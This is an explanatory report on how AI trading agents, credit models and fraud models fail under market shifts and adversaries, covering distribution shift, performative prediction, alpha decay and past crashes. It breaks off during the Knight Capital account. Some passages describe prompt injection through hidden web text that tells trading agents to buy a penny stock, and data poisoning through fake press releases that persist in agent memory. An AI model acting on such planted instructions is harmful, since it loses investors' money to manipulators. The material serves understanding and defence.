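# How AI agents in finance fail when markets change or adversaries exploit them

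## AI trading and decision systems, and what robustness means for them

For decades, banks, funds, brokers and lenders have let software make some of their decisions, such as which shares to buy and at what price, who gets a loan, and which card payments to block. AI systems now make more of these decisions. Some of them are AI agents, which take in information, decide and act, for example by placing an order, without a person approving each step.

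Nearly all AI trading and decision systems rely on past data, which makes them vulnerable in two ways. Patterns in that data can stop holding when markets change, and other people can make money by misleading the system. Robustness usually means a system's ability to cope with both.

### Four kinds of system

Fixed-rule algorithms, the oldest kind, follow rules written by a person. For example, a rule might split an order for 100,000 shares into small pieces and send one a minute, or buy when the 50-day average price rises above the 200-day average. A programmer can read such a rule and work out what it will do with any input, but the algorithm can't detect when the rule has stopped making sense.

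A reinforcement-learning trader learns by trial and error to raise a numerical reward, such as trading profit, instead of following a hand-written rule. At each step it receives information such as recent prices, cash and current holdings, chooses whether to buy, sell or hold, and how much, and gets a reward, typically the change in the account's value minus trading costs. Over many runs through historical or simulated prices, training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network so that actions that lead to a higher total reward become more likely. Unlike the 50-day rule, the resulting trading policy can't be read directly, and it depends on the prices used in training.

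The newest AI trading systems use large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can read news, reason in words and call tools. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) distinguishes trader agents, which decide to buy, hold or sell, from "alpha miners", which search text and numbers for signals that predict returns and often pass those signals to a trader agent. Some designs use one LLM. Others use a team in which analysts read prices and news, researchers debate the case, a risk manager checks the exposure and a trader makes the final choice, though all of these agents may run on the same model. *Beyond Agent Architecture* (Yao and Zheng, 2026) groups published designs into agents built around memory, such as FinMem, teams, such as TradingAgents, and tool-using systems, such as FinAgent. There are also hybrids such as FinRL-DeepSeek, which joins an LLM to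 a reinforcement-learning trader.

Some financial models score borrowers or flag fraud rather than trade. A credit model estimates an applicant's probability of default from their income, debts and repayment history, and the lender approves anyone below a cut-off. A fraud model does much the same for a card payment, in a fraction of a second. This report covers these models alongside trading systems because the people being scored have an obvious reason to learn where the cut-off is. Feedback is also slow, since a lender finds out months later whether a loan was a mistake and never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

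### From input to settled order

Suppose an investor gives an LLM agent $5,000 to manage and tells it to hold shares in a few mid-sized chip makers and sell on bad news. One morning, a headline reports that one of the companies has lost its largest customer.

To make a decision, the agent first receives the headline, a price feed and perhaps the company's filings. Any of these can be late, wrong or about a different company with a similar name. Someone can also deliberately plant false material in the data a system learns from or reads, which is called *data poisoning*. For example, an attacker might post a fake press release on a site from which the agent's news service collects stories.

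Software then combines the headline, the prices and the customer's instruction into one block of text, the prompt, and the LLM answers with a decision, such as selling all 40 shares. Even without an attacker, the LLM can misread the story, treat old news as new, or give different answers to the same prompt. It also can't reliably tell the customer's instructions from the outside data, because both arrive in one stream of text. *Prompt injection* exploits this by hiding instructions in text that an LLM reads, so that it follows them. For example, a web page might contain an instruction for any trading agent to buy a certain penny stock, written in white on a white background.

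Many agents also keep a memory, a store of notes on past news and trades that the software adds to later prompts. Memory lets an agent adapt, but it can also preserve errors. If the fake press release enters the notes, it can influence decisions weeks after the website has taken it down.

The agent calls tools to check a price or place an order. The American broker Robinhood uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for this, which the technology news site The Information describes as a standard that lets authorized agents use outside data and services. A tool can return a stale price, and the agent can call the right tool with the wrong ticker symbol or an extra zero. An attacker who takes over a tool controls both the data it returns to the agent and what happens to the agent's requests.

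A market order accepts whatever price is available, while a limit order sets the worst price the customer will take. The difference can be large in a thinly traded share, and the price may have moved while the LLM was still composing its answer. The broker checks that the account holds the shares and sends the order on. Robinhood charges no commission on share trades; The Information explains that it earns money from the trading firms and exchanges to which it sends its customers' orders. Those firms aim to profit partly from the spread, the gap between the buying and the selling price. After the trade, a clearing house steps in between the buyer and the seller. Settlement, when the cash and the securities change hands, normally happens on the next business day for US shares. In its launch notice of May, Robinhood (2026) promised customers a push notification whenever an agent makes a trade,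 but this comes after the trade has happened.

Academic work covers how these systems make trading decisions far better than how they execute them. Wang and Saxena examined the released code of seven LLM trading designs and found that none of it contains an order-execution path. Yao and Zheng audited 30 studies of LLM trading and found that researchers generally describe the architecture of their agents more clearly than their assumptions about when information became available, when orders would have gone through, and what trading would have cost. These assumptions affect the results. A strategy can look good if it trades at the same closing price that produced its signal, and worse if it has to wait for the next price at which it could actually have traded.

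The other systems follow a shorter version of the same route. A fixed-rule algorithm has no prompt to inject instructions into, but it uses the same price feed and sends the same orders. A credit model's equivalent of an order is a loan approval.

### What counts as robust

A system is robust if its performance stays acceptable when conditions change. Applying this definition requires specifying how performance is measured, the lowest acceptable level and the range of changes. For example, a system might never lose more than 20% in any market like those since 1990, but lose more than that when a stranger publishes a particular headline.

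Two common measures of trading performance are the *Sharpe ratio* and *drawdown*. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns. If a strategy earns an average of 10% a year with a standard deviation of 12%, and government bills pay 4%, its Sharpe ratio is (10 − 4) / 12 = 0.5. Drawdown is the fall in an account's value from an earlier peak. An account that climbs to $12,000 and then falls to $9,000 has a drawdown of 25%. The two measures can rank strategies differently because the Sharpe ratio ignores the order of gains and losses. Ten losing months give the same ratio whether they are scattered over ten years or come in a row, but losses in a row cause a larger drawdown and would probably lead the investor to close the account.

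Most published figures of this sort come from a *backtest*, which simulates a strategy's trades on past market data. For example, one could apply the 50-day rule to every trading day from 2015 to 2024 and add up the results. Robinhood's launch notice suggests that an active trader might backtest a mean-reversion strategy and then let an agent trade it automatically. Such a strategy buys shares after an unusually steep fall, in the hope that their price will return to its average. A trader who relies on the backtest in this way assumes that the coming months will resemble the test period in the ways that affect the strategy.

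The data a trading system meets in use often differs from the data it was built on, without anyone intending it. This difference is called distribution shift, and a change of market regime is one example. A *market regime* is a period in which prices behave in a broadly stable way. The calm rise of US shares through 2017 was one regime, and the crash of February and March 2020 was another. A mean-reversion strategy can do well while prices fluctuate around a level, then lose heavily in a crash, when shares that have fallen a long way keep falling.

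An adversary is a person or program that changes what a system sees or does in order to profit or cause harm. Two methods are data poisoning and prompt injection. *Spoofing*, an older method that needs no AI on either side, means creating a false picture of supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. For example, a trader who wants to sell 500 shares places orders to buy 50,000 just below the current price. Algorithms that treat the queue of waiting orders as a sign of demand push the price up, and the trader sells the 500 shares and cancels the buy orders.

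What a test can show depends on whether the change was deliberate. Unintended changes occur with some frequency, even if it can only be estimated roughly, so it makes sense to measure a system's average performance across past regimes and its performance in the worst one. An adversary searches for an input that makes the system fail, however rare it is in the records, and uses it repeatedly. Mishandling one headline in 10,000 hardly affects an agent's backtest results, but someone who can find and publish that headline can make the agent fail every time.

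Market stress and attacks are related problems, however. Wang and Saxena use "robustness" only for market stress, meaning whether an agent foresees a crash, reacts to it, contains its losses and recovers, and they put attacks under "security". Yet they argue that nobody can assess one without the other, because an attacker can set off the very shock that a fragile agent mishandles. This seems right, though they would probably accept that the money needed to set off a shock limits who can do it. Almost no one can push down the share price of one of the world's largest companies, but a few modest orders and a rumour may be enough to move a small company's.

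### Why finance is a hard case

Many AI systems face changing conditions and hostile users. Wang and Saxena call financial markets the most acute case because adversaries want profit, actions are financially irreversible, and one agent's output immediately becomes another's input.

Someone who tricks a group of trading agents can profit directly from the market, whereas someone who tricks an image classifier still needs a way to turn the mislabelled picture into money. Suppose an attacker borrows 20,000 shares of a small company, sells them at $5.00, plants a false story, and buys the shares back at $4.50 after the agents sell. The attacker gains $10,000 before costs, without access to any agent's account. Predictable agents can also lose money to people who break no laws and simply watch how the agents trade. The Information points out that trading firms might find agents' orders attractive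 if the agents' strategies are easy to anticipate.

A completed share trade is hard to reverse because the buyer may already have resold the shares. Exchanges cancel trades only in narrow circumstances, such as when the price was very far from the market price. An agent that sold shares because of a false headline can buy them back, but at the new price. A loan paid out to an invented borrower is similarly hard to reverse.

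The third difficulty is peculiar to trading: an agent's own orders can move the prices it reacts to. Suppose an agent holds 10,000 shares of a company whose last price was $5.00, and it decides to sell half with a market order. The waiting buyers want 1,000 shares at $4.99, 1,500 at $4.97 and 2,500 at $4.90. The order fills all of these bids at an average of about $4.94 a share, and the last price is now $4.90, a fall of 2%. The price feed does not show that the agent caused the fall. If its instructions include selling after a 2% drop, it sells the other half into a market with even fewer buyers, and any other agent with a similar instruction sells too. Loops of this kind helped deepen the flash crash of May 2010. An ordinary backtest cannot reveal them, because past prices do not respond to the strategy's simulated sales.

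### How widely people use trading agents

The clearest public figures on ordinary customers' use of AI trading agents are for Robinhood, which opened its platform to customers' own agents on 27 May 2026, at first for shares only. Each agent trades from a separate account and can spend only what the customer has moved there. By early July customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts, according to The Information, compared with a customer base of 27.7 million. On 29 September, Robinhood (2026) reported more than 150,000 and announced agents inside its own app for people who have never connected one themselves.

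The newest figure comes from Robinhood's earnings call of 27 October, when chief executive Vlad Tenev told investors that agentic accounts held more than $250 million (Chinese version in 金融界, *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会*, 2026). Agents therefore manage about 0.06% of the close to $400 billion that customers keep on the platform. The average across 150,000 agentic accounts is about $1,700, or less if the number of accounts has grown since September.

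Trading volume is harder to determine. Robinhood says agents use its tools nearly 30 million times a day, but looking up a price also counts as using a tool. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported the figure as the number of times agents were "transacting" on the platform. That is about 200 uses per account per day, which would be a very high rate of trading for accounts of this size but is normal for software that keeps checking the market. A Robinhood vice president, Abhishek Fatehpuria, told The Information in the summer that some customers seemed to use their agentic accounts mainly for research.

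Not all of these systems act alone. By default, the in-app version requires customers to approve each trade. While that setting is on, the software is closer to an adviser than to an AI agent in the strict sense. But customers can turn it off, and Robinhood has announced "Loops", standing instructions that an agent carries out around the clock.

Roberts lists eToro, Public and Coinbase among the other firms that let customers connect agents. Wang and Saxena name RockAlpha and Composer as products in which LLM agents already manage real money. They also note that the most popular academic design has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, the code-sharing site. Stars are bookmarks and don't count running copies, but they suggest that many builders start from the same design.

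The law on who pays when an agent fails is still evolving, according to Roberts. Robinhood warns in its launch notice that agents may misread instructions or act on outdated information, and that AI-driven strategies may do badly in certain market conditions and be hard to stop in real time. Under Robinhood's terms, the customer bears the losses. Roberts reports that the company likens an agent's suggestions to advice from the internet or a friend.

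## Why a strategy that works in one market can fail in the next

Robinhood's warning that AI-driven strategies may do badly in certain market conditions applies to any strategy learned from past data. Such a strategy relies on a statistical pattern that may not last. The economy can change for reasons unrelated to the strategy, traders can exploit the pattern until it stops working, and an adversary can deliberately create a situation in which the pattern is misleading.

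### Training data and later data

Let x be what a system sees, such as recent prices and headlines, and y what it tries to predict, such as tomorrow's return. The distribution P describes how often each combination of x and y occurs in the training period, and Q does the same for the later period in which the system trades. If f is the system's prediction rule and ℓ measures the cost of an error, the expected losses in the two periods are:

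L(f, P) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where (x, y) follows P

L(f, Q) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], where (x, y) follows Q

Training looks for a rule with a low L(f, P), but the investor's results depend on L(f, Q). If ℓ always lies between 0 and a maximum B, the two differ by at most B times the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. So if no event becomes more than 10 percentage points more or less likely, the expected loss rises by at most a tenth of B. But nobody has data from Q during training, so nobody knows how large the distance will be.

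Whether a strategy keeps working also depends on which part of the distribution changes. Suppose a system has learned that shares which fall 5% in a day usually regain 1% the next day. In a more volatile market, 5% falls become more common, but the shares may still recover as before. This is *covariate shift*, in which the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(y | x), stays the same. If the shares keep falling instead, P(y | x) has changed, which is called *concept shift* or concept drift. In markets, this means that the same company characteristic is associated with a different expected return in a different regime, as *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes.

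Fraud models often face *label shift*, in which an outcome becomes more or less common but otherwise looks the same. Suppose 20% of fraudulent payments and 0.1% of honest ones show a certain pattern. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a payment with this pattern is fraudulent about 17% of the time. If fraud triples, that rises to about 38%, but a model built on the old data still estimates 17% and may let the payment through.

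Concept shift is usually the worst of these for a trader. The rule about falling shares still predicts correctly after a covariate shift, though the trader may want smaller positions. After a concept shift, the system keeps buying falling shares but now loses money on them. Each input looks normal, so the only warning comes from the losses. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that tracks what students have learned, calls concept drift perhaps the most difficult shift to adapt to, because it changes P(y | x), which such models try to estimate.

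Covariate shift can still do harm because, as Capponi and colleagues point out, complex models may have to evaluate combinations of characteristics that rarely occur in their training data. In extreme cases, it isn't even clear which kind of shift has happened. In April 2020, the main US oil futures contract traded below zero for the first time. Earlier data contained nothing about what follows a negative oil price, so there is no answer to whether that relationship had changed. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined when old and new inputs don't overlap.

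### A bettor whose edge disappears

A betting example shows how expensive a concept shift can be. A bettor follows a signal that is right 55% of the time, at even money, so a $100 bet either wins or loses $100. If the bettor stakes a fraction s of current wealth each time and wins with probability p, the average growth in the logarithm of wealth per bet is:

g = p ln(1 + s) + (1 − p) ln(1 − s)

The logarithm accounts for compounding. Growth is highest at s = 2p − 1, the Kelly stake, which here is 10%. At that stake, g = 0.55 × ln 1.1 + 0.45 × ln 0.9, or about +0.50% a bet. After 100 bets with 55 wins, $1,000 grows to about $1,650.

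If the market changes and the signal is right only 45% of the time, the same stake gives a g of about −1.51% a bet. After 100 bets with 45 wins, $1,000 becomes about $220. One bet in the bad regime undoes the growth from three in the good one, so the strategy loses money in the long run if the bad regime holds more than about a quarter of the time.

At that break-even point the bettor still wins 52.5% of all bets, but the 10% stake, which suits a 55% win rate, is twice the right amount. With a 5% stake, the bettor would gain only 0.38% a bet in the good regime and lose 0.63% in the bad one, but would stay ahead until the bad regime took up about 37% of the time.

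To stop betting when the regime changes, the bettor must first notice the change. In 100 bets, the number of wins has a standard deviation of about five, so even 45 wins is only two standard deviations below the 55 the bettor expects. By the time the evidence is that strong, the bettor has lost nearly four-fifths of the money.

### How much of the past to use

A trader can also retrain on recent data only, but then has less to learn from. Capponi and colleagues prove a bound on a model's prediction error that makes the trade-off precise. Up to constants, the error is at most the sum of three terms:

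misspecification + estimation error + drift

Misspecification is the error that even the best model of a given type makes, for example because a straight line can't fit a curve. Estimation error comes from having limited data and is larger for complex models. Drift is the largest total variation distance between today's distribution and that of any period in the training window. A longer window reduces estimation error but tends to increase drift. In one simplified case, the best window for a linear model is proportional to 1/√η, where η is how much the true relation moves each period. In this case, if the relation moves 100 times more slowly, the best window is ten times as long.

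Capponi and colleagues give the example of an asset manager who fitted a model in mid-1990 to the previous five years of data. In August an oil shock changed how company characteristics related to returns. Most of the manager's data now came from the old market, and there was too little from the new one to replace it. Capponi and colleagues also prove that no method can fully solve this problem. If the training distributions can lie a distance V from the current one, every method's worst-case error includes a term of order V.

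The same trade-off appeared in the returns of 17 US industries from 1990 to 2016. In the recessions that began in 1990, 2001 and 2007, a linear model beat a random forest, a much more flexible model, in more than half of the industries. The linear model was fitted to the last 64 months and the random forest to all past data, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model or the window mattered more. But in several other years, including 1994 and 2003, the random forest itself did better in at least half of the industries when it was fitted to 64 months instead of the full history. In the 1990 recession, models with medium and long windows did worse than a forecast of zero.

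### When using a model changes the market

Q can also depend on what the trader does, because P(y | x) in a market depends on people's actions, and people respond to predictions and policies. Economists met this problem long before machine learning, when they estimated equations for spending, investment and wages from past data and used them to simulate new government policies. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that such simulations provided no useful information about the effects of a new policy. The equations summarise people's decisions, which depend on what people expect, and a new policy changes what they expect. For example, past data might suggest that higher inflation goes with lower unemployment. If a government creates permanent inflation to exploit this, workers come to expect it and ask for higher wages, and unemployment returns to where it was.

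Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short run, but argued that this was no evidence they could predict the effects of a new policy. Forecasters often re-estimated their equations and corrected them for recent errors, so they could follow a drifting relation without knowing why it drifted. Keynesian economists later questioned how much the critique explained about the 1970s, when inflation and unemployment rose together. Its logic still applies to backtests. If a model predicts next-day returns accurately in a market where nobody trades on its predictions, that is weak evidence that it will do so when a large fund trades on them.

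Charles Goodhart, who advised the Bank of England, had made a related observation in 1975. In Goodhart's words, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote, a pattern observed in data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant separate four ways in which this happens, and a fund that chooses strategies by their backtested Sharpe ratio could meet all of them:

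- *Regressional*: choosing the highest score also selects for luck. If a fund tests 1,000 independent, worthless strategies on ten years of data, the best will have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.
- *Extremal*: the top strategy may borrow far more than the others, and a high score may no longer go with later profit at that level of debt.
- *Causal*: the fund's own trades move the prices that the score assumed.
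- *Adversarial*: someone who wants to sell the fund a strategy shows it only the backtests that went well.

Risk limits can have the same problem. Many banks use value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, such as one in 100. *The Emperor has no Clothes*, a paper on the limits of risk models, argues that market data depend on market behaviour, so statistics from stable times offer little guidance in a crisis. For example, if a rise in measured risk makes many banks sell at once, prices can fall further than they ever did in the data from stable times.

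*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a mathematical theory of such feedback. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The theory also covers *strategic classification*, in which people change their own data to get a more favorable decision.

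Let θ be a model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of data that results when people act on that model. Retraining then follows the rule:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z follows D(θₜ)

A model θ* is *performatively stable* if it minimises the expected loss on D(θ*), the data that results from its own deployment, so retraining it on that data gives the same model again.

Suppose a share rises 1% after a certain signal if nobody trades on it. A fund forecasts a rise of θ% and buys in proportion to the forecast. Its buying uses up part of the 1% rise, leaving (1 − kθ)%, where k measures the fund's effect on the price. The fund then retrains, using the remaining rise as its next forecast. Suppose its first forecast is 1%. If k = 0.5, the forecasts run 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and so on, approaching a stable point of about 0.67. If k = 1, they alternate between 1 and 0 forever.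 If k = 1.5, each forecast is further than the last from the stable point, which is now 0.4.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the *sensitivity*. When the parameters change by some amount, the data distribution moves by at most ε times that amount, in a standard measure of distance between distributions. The number γ describes how strongly the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change. For the fund, with squared-error loss, γ equals β and ε equals k, so the condition is k < 1. If ε is too large, or the loss lacks the required curvature or smoothness, retraining can fail to converge.

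Even a stable model may be of little use to a trader. The fund's stable forecast correctly predicts the remaining rise, but that rise may be too small to cover trading costs. A stable model also does not always have the lowest loss of all possible models when each model's effect on the data is included.

Later work relaxes the convergence condition. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it also uses data from earlier rounds. In the example with k = 1.5, the forecasts settle if the fund averages its last two observations. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that online algorithms converge to stability, no matter how the data respond to the model, if their average loss approaches that of the best fixed model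 in hindsight.

Training only on recent data can help a fund when something outside it changes the market, because older data can then be misleading. But when the fund's own trades cause the change, older data can help keep its strategy stable. A fund whose profits are shrinking may not be able to tell which kind of change is happening.

### How far published patterns weaken

Stock returns can be used to measure how much patterns weaken when investors learn about them. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) studied 97 characteristics, such as company size and recent returns, that academic papers had used to predict which shares would do better. For each one, they simulated buying the fifth of shares with the best predicted returns and selling short the fifth with the worst. These portfolios earned an average of 0.582% a month in the papers'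 original sample periods, 0.402% between the end of the sample and publication, and 0.264% after publication. In a regression that compares each predictor's returns with those in its original sample period, the declines are 26% before publication and 58% after.

The gap between the end of a sample and publication, which averages 56 months, helps to separate two explanations. If a pattern was partly a product of luck or selective reporting, it should weaken as soon as the sample ends. Trading by informed investors should weaken it mainly after publication. Some investors may have traded on the idea earlier, so McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% decline before publication as an upper limit on statistical bias and the remaining 32 percentage points as a lower limit on the effect of publication.

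Other evidence in the study supports the trading explanation. Trading volume in the affected shares rose after publication. Returns after publication were lower for predictors that investors could exploit cheaply, as one would expect if investors were competing away the profit. The decline is still 53% after McLean and Pontiff remove everything that affected all predictors in the same month, so it isn't just a general trend towards more efficient markets.

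But publication may matter less than this suggests. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) searched 29,000 accounting ratios, without using theory, for any that had predicted returns in the same sample periods as the published predictors. After those periods ended, these ratios kept 51% of their original returns, and the published predictors kept 53%. If publication were the main cause of the decline, the unpublished ratios should have kept more of their returns. However, the search often found the same themes as the published papers, such as company investment and share issuance, so investors who traded on a published predictor may have weakened similar unpublished ones too. The paper also found that predictability was much weaker after 2004, which other researchers have attributed to the internet as well as to learning from academic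 papers.

Luck seems to explain less than half of the decline. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (2022) argues that the effect of luck should appear within months of the end of a sample, whereas returns take about ten years to fall by half. The paper attributes 38 percentage points of a 50% decline to a real fall in expected returns. McLean and Pontiff found virtually no decline in the first 12 months after a sample ended. So a pattern is likely to weaken after the period in which it was found, whether investors learn about it from journals or from their own searches.

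AI might speed this up. Tang (2025), in *AlphaAgent*, argues that LLMs rely heavily on existing knowledge when they propose trading signals, so they propose similar ones, which then lose their value faster as more traders use them. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, model the process with a half-life, the time in which a signal loses half its strength:

half-life = ln 2 / (natural rate of decay + extra decay from AI trading)

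Their model gives a half-life of about 18 months at the level of AI use they assume is current, compared with five to seven years before AI. These figures come from a calibrated model and simulations, not from measured lifetimes of real signals. They suggest that crowding could matter a lot, but they are weaker evidence that it has already had an effect this large.

### When an adversary chooses the input

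A low average loss offers little protection against an adversary, who can keep using the one input that a system handles badly. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) expresses the trainer's task as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ in S of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ], where (x, y) follows P

One defence, robust optimisation, tries to solve a two-step problem during training. For each input x, an adversary chooses the change δ from a set S of possible changes that causes the greatest loss. The trainer then chooses the parameters θ that minimise the average of these worst-case losses.

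The answer depends on S, the set of changes that the trainer has to specify in advance. For images, S might contain every change too small for a person to notice. It is much harder to list the headlines, orders and web pages that an adversary could produce. If S leaves out fake press releases, a model can solve the problem perfectly and still treat one as real. *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) notes that adding known attacks to the training data gives no guarantee against new kinds.

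The min-max problem also leaves out the adversary's motive. Its adversary causes the largest possible loss at any cost, but a real manipulator wants a profit and wouldn't risk $10,000 on fake orders to make an agent lose $500, so the formula overstates the threat in this respect. It also allows the adversary only one move, which understates the threat because a real adversary can watch how the agent responds and try again. Finally, the formula averages over P, the old distribution, so a model that withstands every fake headline in a calm market may still fail in a crisis.

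*Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, explains that the theory of performative prediction assumes data respond smoothly to a model, whereas other theories describe what people are trying to gain. This is convenient because nobody knows the aims of every trader in a market. But markets don't always respond smoothly. If many agents have instructions to sell after a 2% fall, a drop of 1.9% may have no effect, while a drop of 2% may set off a wave of selling. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. In a real market, the effect of an agent's orders depends on who else is trading that day, and an adversary can choose a day when there are few buyers.

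## What past failures of automated trading show

Most of the well-documented failures of automated trading happened before LLMs existed. The programs followed fixed rules or fairly simple statistical models, and in several cases a person made the decisive mistake. We can therefore learn little from these incidents about how a modern AI agent reasons, but they show what can happen when programs trade real money in conditions their builders didn't expect, while other traders react.

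### Quantitative funds in August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by computer suffered record losses. The funds were "market-neutral", meaning they bought some shares and sold short an equal value of others, so a general rise or fall in the market should have affected them little. Press reports the following week put their losses for the month at 5% to 30%. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, David Viniar, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

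The funds kept their positions secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, reconstructed the week with a simple stand-in. Each day, their test strategy buys the shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short the ones that did better. The weight of share i on day t is:

wᵢ,ₜ = −(1/N) × (Rᵢ,ₜ₋₁ − Rₘ,ₜ₋₁)

Here N is the number of shares, Rᵢ is the return of share i and Rₘ is the average return of all N. The weights add up to zero, so the strategy is market-neutral. Like any mean-reversion strategy, it loses money when prices keep moving in the same direction.

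The test strategy lost 1.16% on Tuesday, 2.83% on Wednesday and 2.86% on Thursday. The combined loss of 6.85% was 7.6 standard deviations, based on the strategy's daily returns in 2006. The strategy gained 5.92% on Friday and ended the week down 0.43%.

Khandani and Lo think that at least one large fund suddenly closed a portfolio of this kind, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgage debt. To do so, it had to sell the shares it owned and buy back the ones it had sold short, which moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Some of those funds then cut their own positions to reduce risk, which pushed prices further the same way. Stock, bond and currency indexes did not move unusually on the Tuesday and Wednesday, so no obvious news explained the losses. The rebound on Friday also supports this explanation, because it suggests that prices had moved under selling pressure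 rather than because the companies' prospects had changed.

Borrowing made the losses much larger. The test strategy's average return, before trading costs, had fallen from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, and funds borrowed more to keep their returns up. Holding $8 of positions for every $1 of capital multiplies the test strategy's returns by four. A fund that did this would have lost about 25% in three days, and Friday's rebound would have brought it back to 7% below where it started. If it had halved its positions on Thursday night, it would have ended the week about 16% down, even though cutting risk after a loss is normally prudent.

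Khandani and Lo (2008), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, used records of individual trades to date the selling more precisely. They found signs that funds had begun closing positions in July, a short burst of selling on the morning of 1 August, and a longer one from the market's opening on Monday 6 August until 1 pm. They also found signs that market makers, the traders who continually offer to buy and sell, began putting less money at risk on 8 August, which left fewer buyers for what the funds were selling.

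These losses can be explained without a bug or a bad forecast. The funds' statistical models may have worked as intended, but they did not account for how many other funds held the same shares. A backtest probably would not have revealed this danger. In Khandani and Lo's simulation, the test strategy showed no sign of stress in August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management suffered extreme losses. Far less money was invested in such strategies then.

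### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell to about 9% below its opening level, then regained most of the sudden drop within about 20 minutes. Staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), spent almost five months reconstructing the event. They concluded that a single large sell order had triggered it when investors were already worried about European debt.

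Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*, citing the New York Times, identifies the seller as the mutual fund company Waddell & Reed. The company used an algorithm to sell $4.1 billion of E-Minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the algorithm was set to sell 75,000 contracts at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. A sale of this size would usually take about five hours, but this one took 20 minutes.

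The volume rule created a feedback loop. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, the algorithm sells 900 in the next. If they exchange 20,000, it sells 1,800, even if the extra trading comes from people trying to sell their holdings. CNNMoney (2010) reported that high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less, absorbed much of the selling at first. Then they began to sell too. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official finding that, in 14 seconds at the worst of the crash, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. Very little of the high volume therefore came from fast traders who were willing to keep what they bought.

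Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold shares, so the fall spread to the stock market. Futures prices began to recover first. CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, credits an automatic five-second pause in trading, during which traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. In the stock market, many dealers had withdrawn, and some sell orders were matched with "stub quotes", placeholder bids as low as one cent that dealers never expected anyone to accept. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

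Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some market participants doubted the official explanation. CME defended the large order as a legitimate hedge, noting that its 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of volume while the order was being carried out. The second figure is a weak defence because an algorithm that follows volume at 9% will have a share of about 9% whether the market is healthy or collapsing. Fast traders passing contracts back and forth had also inflated the volume. CME's better point is that prices were already falling before the order began, so the order cannot explain the whole decline.

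Five years later, in 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with spoofing the E-Mini market with large sell orders on that day and many others. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. The false orders may have discouraged buyers, but by the CFTC's own timeline, Sarao's program stopped shortly before the steepest part of the fall, so his spoofing was at most one contributing cause.

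The selling algorithm was fixed code that followed its settings, and the clearest error was the operator's decision to let it sell regardless of price. There is no sign that a learned model played a central part, though high-frequency trading firms do not publish how their programs make decisions.

### Knight Capital's faulty deployment in 2012

On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because it installed software incorrectly. Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, traces the problem back nine years.

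Knight used a program that split customers' orders into pieces and sent them to exchanges. In 2003, it stopped using one of the program's functions, Power Peg, but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and nobody tested the function again. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's on/off setting to activate it. A technician then copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth.

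When customers' orders arrived on 1 August with the setting switched on, the eighth server ran Power Peg. Without a working counter, it kept sending new orders to the market for customer orders that were already filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion. While trying to fix the problem, its staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well.

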